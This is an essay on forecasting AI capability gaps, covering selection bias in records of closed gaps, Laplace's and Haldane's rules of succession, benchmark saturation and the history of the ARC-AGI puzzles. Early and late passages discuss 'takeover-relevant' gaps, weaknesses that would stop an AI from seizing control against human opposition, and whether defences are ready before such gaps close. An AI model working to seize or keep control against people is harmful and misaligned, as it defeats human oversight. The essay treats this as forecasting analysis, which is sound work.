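# What Closed AI Capability Gaps Show About Unmeasured Ones: Selection Effects in Forecasting

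## The record of closed gaps and the inference drawn from it

Large language models are AI systems that learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it, and most general-purpose AI now builds on them. Their abilities are uneven across tasks that people find similarly hard, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. In 2024, according to Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the best models correctly answered about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions but had trouble telling whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. A capability gap is a kind of task on which AI systems do clearly worse than competent people, although they match or beat people on tasks that seem as hard.

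Many gaps have closed, some within a year or two, and forecasters often use those closures to predict what will happen to the remaining weaknesses. This reasoning matters most for takeover-relevant gaps, which are weaknesses that would stop an AI system from seizing and keeping control against human opposition. One contributor to *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines*, a LessWrong forum discussion, gave self-directed learning as an example. An AI system would need it for a wholly new task such as taking over the world, and the models of the time lacked it, but the contributor thought it fairly easy to add. Some weaknesses are also unmeasured gaps, for which no test with comparable scores exists, so forecasters have little evidence except what has happened to other gaps.

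### Closure and saturation

Most evidence about closed gaps comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A gap closes when the best systems reach a stated human standard on that kind of task, so whether it has closed depends on the standard chosen. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts models and people on one scale by subtracting the average human score from the model's score and dividing by the human standard deviation. On the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −1.02 and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored +0.47. The gap closed between those two models if the standard is the average person, but it was still open if the standard is a good solver, one standard deviation above average.

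Saturation is something else. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, built an index of this from the lead of the best model over the fifth-best, s₁ − s₅, and the statistical noise (SE) to expect in that difference:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²)

An S near 1 means that the lead is small compared with the noise. The noise estimate is deliberately high, since it treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on 10,000 questions. SE is then about 4.4 percentage points, R about 0.45 and S about 0.82, which is above the 0.7 threshold for high saturation. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks in the study had high or very high saturation.

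That figure is not a count of closed gaps, because five models bunched together at a poor score would also get a high S. Akhtar and colleagues call that case stagnation. A benchmark can also count as unsaturated after its gap has closed, as ARC-AGI does in their list. Saturation does reliably change what developers publish. Several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score in the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

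### The closures people cite

The same few cases come up again and again:

- Doctoral-level science questions: GPT-4 did little better than guessing on a benchmark called GPQA, and 18 months later the best models outscored specialists.
- Competition mathematics: AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- Abstract grid puzzles: Gemini 3 Pro passed the human average on ARC-AGI-1.
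- Programming contests: the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 reached the 96th percentile on the contest site Codeforces.

Much of the rapid AI progress in mathematics and programming comes from one training method, reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. Developers give problems with known answers to a model that has already learned from text. The model attempts each problem several times, writing out its reasoning. A program scores each attempt by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running the code against tests. Training then makes reasoning like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to write worked solutions or grade the reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model this way with no human-written reasoning to imitate, and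 its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The method needs hard questions, a lot of computing power and a reliable check, and reliable checks are scarce outside a few fields. Toner mentions business strategy and the scheduling of a child's summer camps as tasks that lack a good automatic score.

### The inference, premise by premise

From closures like these many people draw a forecast. Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

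1. Many weaknesses that people said would last closed within a few years.
2. The weaknesses that remain are like them in the respects that matter.
3. So the remaining weaknesses will probably close soon.

The historical premise is largely true, but each case depends on exactly what the sceptic denied. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, held in 2024 that the language-model approach was fundamentally incapable of general reasoning. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* contrasts that view with forecasts that AI would do the work of AI researchers by 2027. Models have since passed the human average on the first version of the puzzles, but they were trained with reinforcement learning as well as on text. They refute Chollet only if they still count as examples of the approach he was criticising.

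Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, argues that AI experts have repeatedly said language models could not do something without a new paradigm, only for the models to do it a year or two later. In a favourite example, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posed a question about everyday physics that he thought such models would not learn to answer, and GPT-4 answered it within about a year. Kokotajlo concludes that the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes the next barrier. They should explain whether the missing ability is all-or-nothing or comes in degrees, and how to measure progress on it. If there has been no progress, they should also rule out other explanations for that.

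This is good evidence against forecasts in which an expert looks at how a model works and declares some task beyond it. It is weaker evidence about dates because, as a critic in the same exchange objected, refuting a reason to expect a gap to last doesn't give us a reason to expect it to close within two or three years. Expert opinion was also never a very high standard to beat. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines* cites, the median time to an even chance of human-level AI was 23 years or 92 years, depending on how the survey phrased the question.

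### What justifies the induction?

Kokotajlo leaves the similarity premise mostly unstated. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen tried to make it explicit in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written dialogue with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. Demski put the chance of a general, self-improving AI by 2029 at around 50%. Benson-Tilsen reconstructed the reasoning behind such estimates as an induction: AI systems keep performing new tasks, so even if they still do much worse on truly novel or creative ones, current research will soon fix that.

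Benson-Tilsen thought the inference was missing a premise and suggested three candidates. The first was that AI's successes had been gradually moving towards more novel tasks and would continue to do so, about which he asked, "WHAT JUSTIFIES THIS INDUCTION??" The second was that uncreative systems might be enough to help human researchers build creative ones sooner. The third was that current systems might already be creative.

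The question arises from what he calls a missing update. When a model does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people conclude that the model is more general than they had thought, but they should also conclude that the task required less general intelligence. Any closed gap supports both conclusions to some degree. If the model became more general, other gaps should be shrinking too, but if the task was easier than it looked, closing the gap is poor evidence about the rest.

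Demski tried to supply the justification. He first observed that models had gone from primary-school to graduate-level writing in about six years, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near the human level. He dropped this argument because models learn from data that people produce, which would explain a stall at that level. He kept an argument about training methods. A model that imitates text can at best match the kind of writing people produce in large amounts. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Training on checked answers needs no human judge, but it works only where a check exists. Developers had made two such changes in a few years, and Demski expected more. Larger models also learn more from each example, and in the BabyLM Challenge, which limits training text to roughly what a person encounters, researchers reached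 the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because that level is far below current models. Demski added that developers can keep trying fixes until one works.

All of this bears on the similarity premise. Demski in effect claims that the remaining gaps have the same sort of causes as the closed ones, such as models that are too small or training that rewards the wrong thing. This argument is reasonable when researchers can name a gap's cause, but otherwise it rests on an expectation that the cause will turn out to be familiar.

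Demski complained in 2025 that when he asked a language model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually hid a basic logical error, and that newer versions only made the error harder to find. AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems, including some that Paul Erdős had posed, so Demski's own example now favours the induction. Benson-Tilsen answers that proving something unproved is a much broader target than producing a new concept that mathematicians find interesting, and that the second is the ability in question. A sceptic could keep giving this kind of answer, declaring each closed gap to have been the wrong one. But Benson-Tilsen did commit himself to a sign that would count, saying he would find it surprising and alarming if mathematicians began taking new concepts from models' reasoning and using them in further theory.

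### "No blockers" and "we just need X"

People often fill in the missing premise with one of two intuitions, both of which Benson-Tilsen had already answered in an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The "no blockers" intuition is that researchers have removed the obstacles to AGI, so it could arrive at any time. He replies that a bridge does not hold weight merely because nothing prevents it from doing so, since somebody has to know how to build one.

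Kokotajlo objected that some things do succeed unless something blocks them. Animal breeders, for example, get results without understanding the biology. Benson-Tilsen grants the point but explains that breeders select among animals that evolution has already optimised, just as an engineer designing a variant of a familiar device draws on earlier designs that worked. Success by default depends on a stock of existing solutions. Forecasters can use this point because the stock differs from gap to gap. Exam science and contest mathematics came with many worked solutions, but Benson-Tilsen argues that people have left almost no record of the false starts and discarded ideas from which a model might learn to invent new ways to think.

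People with the "we just need X" intuition expect that adding one missing ingredient, such as memory, self-play or continual learning, will be enough for the rest to follow. The LessWrong contributor argues this way that a model will be capable of self-directed learning once it has a memory for past events and can decide what is worth learning. Benson-Tilsen answers that a working example of X is seldom the most powerful version of X. AlphaZero mastered board games by playing against itself, but its self-play was much poorer than the kind through which children learn. The warning is fair, but a weak form of memory might still be enough to close a particular gap, even if it falls far short of what its advocates imagine.

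The two sides agree on most of the history but disagree about whether the remaining gaps resemble the closed ones. By 2026 the disagreement had become more specific. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI systems would succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The forecast covers only tasks that are easy to verify and need little new thinking, and at 90% reliability the figure drops to hours or days. Even this forecast of very fast progress is limited to tasks with features that many of the remaining gaps lack.

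### Whether, how soon, and before what

People on both sides also treat three different questions as one: whether a gap will ever close, how soon it will close, and whether it will close before some other event.

People disagree less about whether AI will eventually match or surpass humans than the tone of the debate suggests. Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within the next 10 to 15 years or so and a further 40–45% chance over the following 45 years, with a median around 2075. Those timelines are long, but they don't amount to denying that AGI will arrive. Toner expects jaggedness to persist but regards that as compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things.

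A sceptic could be right that current methods will not produce AGI and still be wrong about how soon it will arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but denies that this puts it far off. The essay lists landmarks on the way to current models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the transformer design in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. From 1967 on, the intervals shrink from 43 years to two. Some of the shrinkage may come from the choice of landmarks, since steps look bigger when they are recent, but needing one more idea the size of the last few would not delay AGI by much. Demski expects the yearly chance of superhuman AI to fall steeply if it has not arrived by 2030, because investment in computing cannot keep growing at its present rate.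 If he is right, even an accurate record of how fast gaps closed up to 2026 would mislead a forecaster about the 2030s. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, would not be surprised if language models surpassed experts at most economically useful thinking within three to five years, or if they merely got cheaper and better in the ordinary way.

The order of events can matter more than either. Demski argues that AI systems could lag behind people in many respects and still speed up AI research, with the lagging abilities catching up afterwards. A gap might then protect people for a time and close soon after. For a takeover-relevant gap, the relevant question might be whether some defence is finished before the gap closes. A gap that closes in 2031 stays open long enough if the defence is ready in 2030, but not if it is ready in 2032. Records of how long earlier gaps took to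 close do not include the date when the defence will be ready.

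## When closed gaps are a representative sample

A forecaster who assumes that the remaining gaps resemble the closed ones is treating the closed gaps as a representative sample, much as a pollster interviews some voters to learn about the rest. Survey statisticians have worked out fairly exactly when this kind of inference is safe, and most of their conditions also apply to AI.

### Population, frame and inclusion

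The population is the set of cases that a forecast is about. For capability gaps, it could be every weakness that AI systems had on a given date, including those nobody had noticed. Any count of these weaknesses is partly a convention, because "bad at planning" could be one weakness or fifty depending on how finely one divides tasks.

The sampling frame is the list of cases that can enter the sample. In a telephone poll, it is a list of phone numbers, which leaves out people without a phone. For AI gaps, it is roughly the set of weaknesses that somebody has described clearly enough for others to check later. The coverage probability is the chance that a member of the population is in the frame, and *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples* (2023) warns that it may be zero for hard-to-reach groups.

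The probability of inclusion, written π, is the chance that a particular case ends up in the sample. A simple random sample gives every case the same π. For AI gaps, π depends on what researchers find interesting, what they can score easily and which results other people repeat, rather than on a sampling design.

Benchmarks have the same problem on a smaller scale, because their questions are a sample of all the questions that could test the same ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their questions, and 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data was easy to get. One of the paper's examples is AIME, an American mathematics competition. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles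 larger numbers.

NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a 2026 publication from the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates for the wider universe have larger error margins, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the universe. Even the larger margins account only for questions similar to those in the benchmark, not for abilities that nobody wrote questions about.

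### What the rule of succession assumes

Suppose critics have named twelve gaps and all twelve closed within two years. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that a thirteenth will also close in that time. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) shows that the rule needs two assumptions.

The first is exchangeability, meaning that before the outcomes are known, there is no reason to expect one gap to behave differently from another. More exactly, the probability of any pattern of outcomes depends only on how many gaps close, not on which ones. A forecaster who treats gaps A, B and C as exchangeable gives "A and B close but C stays open" the same probability as "A and C close but B stays open". The gaps don't have to be independent. Seeing A close can raise the forecaster's probability that B will close, and the forecaster couldn't learn from experience otherwise.

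The other assumption is about the starting point. Let p be the unknown share of gaps that close within two years, and suppose that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. For a given p, the chance that n gaps all close is pⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives

P(n out of n close) = ∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = 1/(n+1)

By the same formula the chance that n+1 out of n+1 close is 1/(n+2). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next gap closes, given that the first n did:

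P(next closes | n out of n closed) = (n+1)/(n+2)

With n = 12 this is 13/14, or about 93%. If only r of the n gaps closed, the same reasoning gives (r+1)/(n+2). Zabell shows that the answer is the same for a finite population of gaps of any size, as long as every possible number of closures is equally likely at the start.

Exchangeability alone would not give 13/14. If a forecaster knew that exactly 12 of 13 gaps would close, but not which, the gaps would be exchangeable, and after 12 closures the forecaster would be certain that the last one would stay open. The starting assumption about p rules out such cases, but it is itself a strong assumption, since it implies that before any evidence a gap is as likely as not to close within two years.

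The rule also gives a much lower probability that several gaps will all close. The chance that the next z gaps all close is (n+1)/(n+z+1). After 12 closures out of 12, the chance that ten more all close is 13/23, or 57%, although each of the ten has a 93% chance on its own. A forecast that depends on an AI system overcoming ten separate weaknesses should use the lower figure.

Laplace himself illustrated the rule with the sunrise. From a 5,000-year record, he calculated odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise again the next day. Critics have mocked him for this ever since, but they tend to leave out his next sentence, where he says the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what produces the days and seasons. The rule accounts only for repetition, so a forecaster who knows anything else about the cases should use that knowledge.

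For AI gaps, the most useful extra knowledge is how the cases got into the record. Zabell mentions an old worry that we infer the colour of all ravens from only the ones in our own neighbourhood. If easy gaps are more likely to be recorded, then knowing only that one gap is in the record and another is not is a reason to expect the first to close sooner, so recorded and unrecorded gaps are not exchangeable. A longer record doesn't help, because the rule's estimate just gets closer to the closure rate of the kind of gap that gets recorded.

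### A hundred weaknesses

Three effects can make a record of gaps overstate how readily gaps close in general. With selection, people more often notice easy gaps, which would have closed quickly anyway. With causation, noticing a gap makes it close sooner, for example because developers start working on it. With reporting, people notice a gap but record its outcome only, or mainly, if it closes.

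Suppose that, of 100 weaknesses, 40 are easy to score and 60 are hard. People notice three quarters of the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones. Of the weaknesses they notice, 80% of the easy ones and a third of the hard ones close within two years.

| | Easy to score | Hard to score | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Noticed | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Noticed and closed within two years | 24 | 2 | 26 (72%) |
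| Unnoticed | 10 | 54 | 64 |
| Unnoticed and closed, if notice changes nothing | 8 | 18 | 26 (41%) |
| Unnoticed and closed, if notice speeds closing | 5 | 9 | 14 (22%) |

The record shows 26 closures in 36 cases. A forecaster who applied the rule of succession to it would give the next weakness a 27/38 (71%) chance of closing.

If notice changes nothing, unnoticed weaknesses close at the same rates as noticed ones of their type, and 26 of the 64 do so. The fall from 72% to 41% is all due to selection, since the noticed group is mostly easy and the unnoticed group mostly hard. There is a general formula for this sort of bias. Write y for each weakness's chance of closing. Then, on average,

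rate in the record − rate in the population = Cov(π, y) / mean(π)

The covariance, Cov(π, y), is positive when weaknesses that are more likely to be included also tend to be more likely to close. In the example, the covariance is 0.0728 and the mean of π is 0.36, so the bias is about 0.20. This is the difference between the 72% of weaknesses that close in the record and the 52% that close among all 100. The formula doesn't include the number of cases, so a record ten times as long, gathered in the same way, would have the same bias.

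Now suppose that weaknesses do close faster when people notice them, and that unnoticed ones close at rates of only 0.5 if easy and 1/6 if hard. Then 14 of the 64 unnoticed weaknesses close, or 22%. The noticed cases are the same as before, so a forecaster cannot tell from the record whether 41% or 22% of the unnoticed ones close. To find out, someone would have to track weaknesses that got no attention.

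Because attention helps cause weaknesses to close, a forecaster also has to consider how likely an unnoticed weakness is to attract attention, as well as how hard it is to fix. If people noticed all 64 remaining weaknesses and developers gave them the same attention as the first 36, then 26 would close in the following two years instead of 14.

Selective reporting can bias the record further. Of the 36 noticed weaknesses, 26 closed and ten stayed open. If people write up every closure but only half of the failures, the published record shows 26 closures in 31 cases, or 84%. If they write up no failures, it shows 26 out of 26, and the rule of succession gives the next weakness a 96% chance of closing. An unbroken run of closures is therefore weak evidence unless someone also tracked the failures. Recording only finished cases also makes closures look faster than they are, a bias called right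 truncation.

Selection can also favour the hard gaps. Critics of AI might prefer to publicise weaknesses that they expect to last. Suppose they noticed 5 of the 40 easy weaknesses and 45 of the 60 hard ones, and that being noticed didn't affect whether a weakness closed. The record would then show 19 closures in 50 cases, or 38%, while 33 of the 50 unnoticed weaknesses, or 66%, would close. Such a record could make a forecaster too cautious. Even if closed gaps are a biased sample, we can't tell the direction of the bias until we know who chose them and why.

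### Correcting the record by weighting

When statisticians know that some kinds of case are over-represented, they usually correct for it by weighting. A case with a one in ten chance of inclusion stands for ten members of the population, so it counts ten times. *Adjusted Logistic Propensity Weighting Methods for Population Inference* (2020) defines the weight as

w = 1/π

In the example, each noticed easy weakness gets a weight of 4/3 and each noticed hard one a weight of 10. The 24 easy closures then count as 32 and the 2 hard closures as 20. The weighted total is 52 closures out of 100 weaknesses, which is the right answer if noticing a weakness does not affect whether it closes.

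Weighting removes the bias, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on the few available cases of the underrepresented kind. Here, six hard cases represent 60, so if three of them had closed rather than two, the estimate would have been 62% instead of 52%.

It also depends on several conditions, including conditional exchangeability, which *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) sets out for surveys of volunteers. Cases inside and outside the sample may differ overall, but those with the same relevant characteristics must have the same expected outcome. In the example, noticed and unnoticed hard weaknesses must be equally likely to close. If being noticed makes a weakness close sooner, this condition fails, and the weighted figure of 52% estimates the share that would close if people noticed every weakness. In fact, only 40 of the 100 weaknesses close.

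The condition also fails if inclusion depends directly on the outcome, as it does when people report closures more often than failures. Statisticians call such a sample nonignorable, and according to *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024), much of the existing literature assumes this problem does not arise. Sorting gaps into easy and hard does not fix the problem, because failures are still underreported within each type.

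Weighting also requires an estimate of π. For volunteer surveys, statisticians estimate it by comparing the volunteers with a separate random sample of the same population. Forecasters of AI gaps can't do this because they have no complete list of weaknesses to sample from. They can guess that researchers are several times more likely to notice a weakness that is easy to score than one that is hard to score, and check how much the forecast changes as they vary the guess. But the corrected forecast still depends on the accuracy of that guess.

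Weighting cannot correct for cases that had no chance of inclusion. If π = 0, then 1/π is undefined, and the sample contains no such cases to weight. Suppose that 30 of the 60 hard weaknesses would show up only in projects lasting years, and that nobody runs such projects with AI. The six hard weaknesses that people noticed must then have come from the other 30, so each has a π of 1/5 and a weight of 5. Weighting now gives 42 closures among the 70 weaknesses that people could have noticed. The record contains no information about the 30 that nobody could have noticed, so the share of the full 100 that closes could be anything from 42% to 72%.

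A forecaster who didn't know about the hidden 30 would use the old weight of 10, get 52%, and have no sign of the error. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) makes the same point about surveys. Even knowing π exactly for every case in the sample would not make the inference valid, because those cases have a positive π by definition. Wu, in *Author's response to comments*, considers zero inclusion to be as serious a problem as inclusion that depends on the outcome.

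The bias from missing part of a population depends on how large that part is and how much it differs from the rest. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) adds that any correction needs further information about the missing cases. For AI, this might be an understanding of why the hidden weaknesses exist, or a test designed to reach them. Suppose 70 of 100 weaknesses are visible and 42 of those close, a rate of 60%. If such a test showed that only 3 of the 30 hidden ones close, the overall rate would be 45%.

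### When a biased sample still predicts well

Selection bias matters only if the noticed and unnoticed gaps differ in their chance of closing. Suppose one shared cause, such as growth in training compute, closes all 36 noticed gaps and all 64 others within two years. People still noticed the easy ones far more often, but y is the same for every gap, so its covariance with π is zero and the bias disappears. The same would hold if performance on every task depended on a single underlying ability, which researchers call a common factor.

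The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a version of the rule of succession in 1932 that allows for this possibility, and Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, correct and extend it. Start with an even chance that a general law holds and every gap closes. If there is no such law, use Laplace's assumption as before. The law predicts n closures in a row with certainty, whereas Laplace's assumption gives them a probability of 1/(n+1), so the record multiplies the odds on the law by n+1. After 12 closures the law has a probability of 13/14. The chance that the next gap closes is

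1 − 1/(n+2)²

which for n = 12 is 195/196, or 99.5%. The difference is greater for several gaps at once. The chance that ten more all close rises from 57% under Laplace's rule to 97% under Haldane's.

So two forecasters can agree on every closure in the record and reach very different conclusions, because one of them takes the possibility of a shared cause seriously from the start. The 19th-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, whom Wagenmakers and colleagues quote, thought people normally reason this way. In his view, someone who already believes that uniform laws govern a subject will take one instance of something new as seriously as they would take many if they didn't hold that belief.

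Haldane's calculation still treats the 12 closures as a fair test of the law, but a biased record weakens the test. Suppose all 12 gaps were so easy that each had a 95% chance of closing even without a shared cause. The chance of all 12 closing without the law would then be 0.95¹², or 54%, so the record would raise the probability of the law from 50% to only 65%. Closures of hard gaps would be much stronger evidence. If each hard gap had a one in three chance of closing without a shared cause, two closures would multiply the odds on the law by nine, while the 12 easy closures would less than double them.

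A biased sample can therefore predict very well if there is a shared cause, but it is poor evidence that there is one. Anyone arguing from closed gaps to general progress should put most weight on the closures that nobody would have expected without a shared cause.

A shared cause also makes forecasts go wrong together. If separate efforts close separate gaps, the failure of one effort doesn't affect the forecasts for the others. But if computing power closes them all and its growth slows, as Demski expects it to, every forecast that relied on that growth will be too optimistic.

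### Counting correlated tests

Closures with a shared cause also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If two benchmarks measure nearly the same ability, an improvement that closes one gap will also close the other, so a forecaster who treats the closures as two separate successes is counting the same improvement twice.

Researchers have recently tried to measure how much of this double counting there is. They begin with a table of many models' scores on k benchmarks, work out how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates, and extract from the correlations a set of eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₖ. Each eigenvalue gives the amount of variation along one independent direction in the scores. The effective number of tests is then

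d = (λ₁ + … + λₖ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₖ²)

If all k benchmarks are uncorrelated, the eigenvalues are equal and d = k. If the benchmarks all rank models identically along a single scale, one eigenvalue contains all the variation and d = 1. For k benchmarks in which every pair has the same correlation r, the formula becomes

d = k / (1 + (k−1)r²)

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7 between each pair, d is about 1.9.

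Real benchmarks overlap about this heavily. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied the measure to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that reported six scores for each of 4,576 models, and found an effective number of 1.7. Scores on two of the six tests, BBH (reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge), had a correlation of 0.96, so by the formula the pair counts as 1.04 tests. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) used a much more varied set of 31 benchmarks, including coding, mathematics, writing and work by AI agents, with scores for 49 leading models. The effective number was 7.1 for all the models and 5.7 for the better half.

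These numbers depend on which models are included. Wang compared 295 models on 12 benchmarks and found an effective number of 2.1, which rose to 4.8 when only the better half were included. Large models beat small ones at nearly everything, and this difference dominates the results when both are included. Sha and Zhao found that scores on a mathematics test and a reasoning test had a correlation of about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. They treat their measure as an upper bound for screening out redundant tests and advise against reading it as a count of separate abilities.

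If 12 closures are only as informative as two independent ones, the rule of succession gives the next gap a 3/4 chance of closing instead of 13/14. This estimate is rough because d measures whether the same models do well on two benchmarks, while a forecaster needs to know whether the two gaps close for the same reason. Models could rank identically on two benchmarks today and still reach the human standard on them years apart, if one standard is much higher. The 3/4 figure also applies only to a gap unrelated to the 12. If the next gap has the same cause as they did, its chance of closing could be higher than 13/14.

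Wang derived a limit on how different two models could be while getting the same scores. For abilities that the benchmarks cover, the limit shrinks slowly as researchers add tests. With an effective number of five, halving it takes 16 times as many benchmarks. For abilities that no benchmark covers, the limit shrinks only if researchers add new kinds of tests.

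## How publicity and prizes turn a weakness into a training target

Testing for a weakness can lead developers to work on it, so the gap may close sooner than it would have without the test. Usually, a critic describes the weakness and someone turns it into a benchmark, which gives developers a score to raise and often examples to train on. A prize adds money and a deadline. Once companies begin to publish their scores, they also have a commercial reason to work on the task. Targeting is developers' effort to improve a particular ability through data, training or system design.

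The ARC-AGI puzzles went through all of these steps, and their organisers kept unusually good records. They are also evidence against the idea that attention alone closes gaps, because AI systems failed to solve the first set through five years of publicity.

### What a puzzle asks

François Chollet published the first puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system could learn something new from very few examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. A simple rule might be to fill each closed shape with yellow. The test-taker must work out the rule and gets two attempts to draw the result of applying it to a new grid.

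The puzzles need no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children acquire by about age four, such as objects and counting. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%. A program can check an answer instantly by comparing two grids, so developers can train models on puzzles like these using the automatic scoring that worked for mathematics and code.

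### From 2019 to o3

The first public contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. Programs of this kind dominated for the next three years, through two more contests, each with $100,000 in prizes. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024.

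In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, with more than $1 million in prizes. The best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% in about six months. Much of the improvement came from test-time training, in which a system briefly retrains on a puzzle's examples before answering it. The prize also attracted effort that it didn't pay for. ARC Prize (2024) reports that at least seven well-funded startups had shifted their priorities to the puzzles, and that several large companies told the organisers they had started internal projects.

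That December, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this a breakthrough but disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles. The test puzzles were different, so o3 had not simply memorised the answers. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped.

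We can partly answer this question using the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI said that it had not trained this version directly on the puzzles, although some indirect exposure was likely because they are public. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. Without direct training on the puzzles, the released model closed about two thirds of the gap between GPT-4o's 5% and the preview's 75.7%. We can't attribute the remaining third to puzzle training, because the two versions were different models, the preview had more computing power, and OpenAI had tuned the released one for use in its products.

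### ARC-AGI-2 and training on lookalikes

The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The format was the same, but the rules combined more steps, and people needed about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. The released o3 had solved about half of the first set but scored under 3% on the new one.

The 2025 contest winner, a team from NVIDIA, reached 24.03% with test-time training and large numbers of artificial puzzles. General commercial models already scored higher. ARC Prize (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, and the company Poetiq raised Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% by adding its own software. The software has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program and fixes its errors (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*). By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached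 89.2% without such software, according to ARC Prize's results table.

Even when test puzzles are hidden, a developer can train a model on close imitations of them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work. The developer asks a model to invent more puzzles in the same style, then trains the model on them, checking its answers automatically. After millions of rounds, the model has practised on so many similar puzzles that the hidden ones are hardly new to it.

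The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two sets, intentionally or not. Its published evidence is some reasoning from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, yet the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are ARC's colours for those numbers. The model had clearly learned from a lot of ARC material. This doesn't show that Google generated millions of puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much such exposure raised the scores.

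*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the contest passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the threshold for the grand prize, in the results of 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen's winning system scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Contest systems run offline with limited compute, so the result shows that open systems using little compute can now do what only large commercial models could do a few months earlier.

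### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the still puzzles with small games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a handful of actions, but has to find out by experimenting what the actions do and how to win. Each game has several levels that build on one another. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten ordinary people finished it on their first try.

The score measures how efficiently a system plays. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the AI system takes a actions, then

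level score = (h/a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. To save money, the foundation stops a run at about five times the human number of actions, where the score would be only 4%. A system that needed six times as many actions on every level would therefore score zero, although it could finish the games. If its successor needed only twice as many, the score would jump to 25%. Some of the suddenness in the 2026 results may come from this rule.

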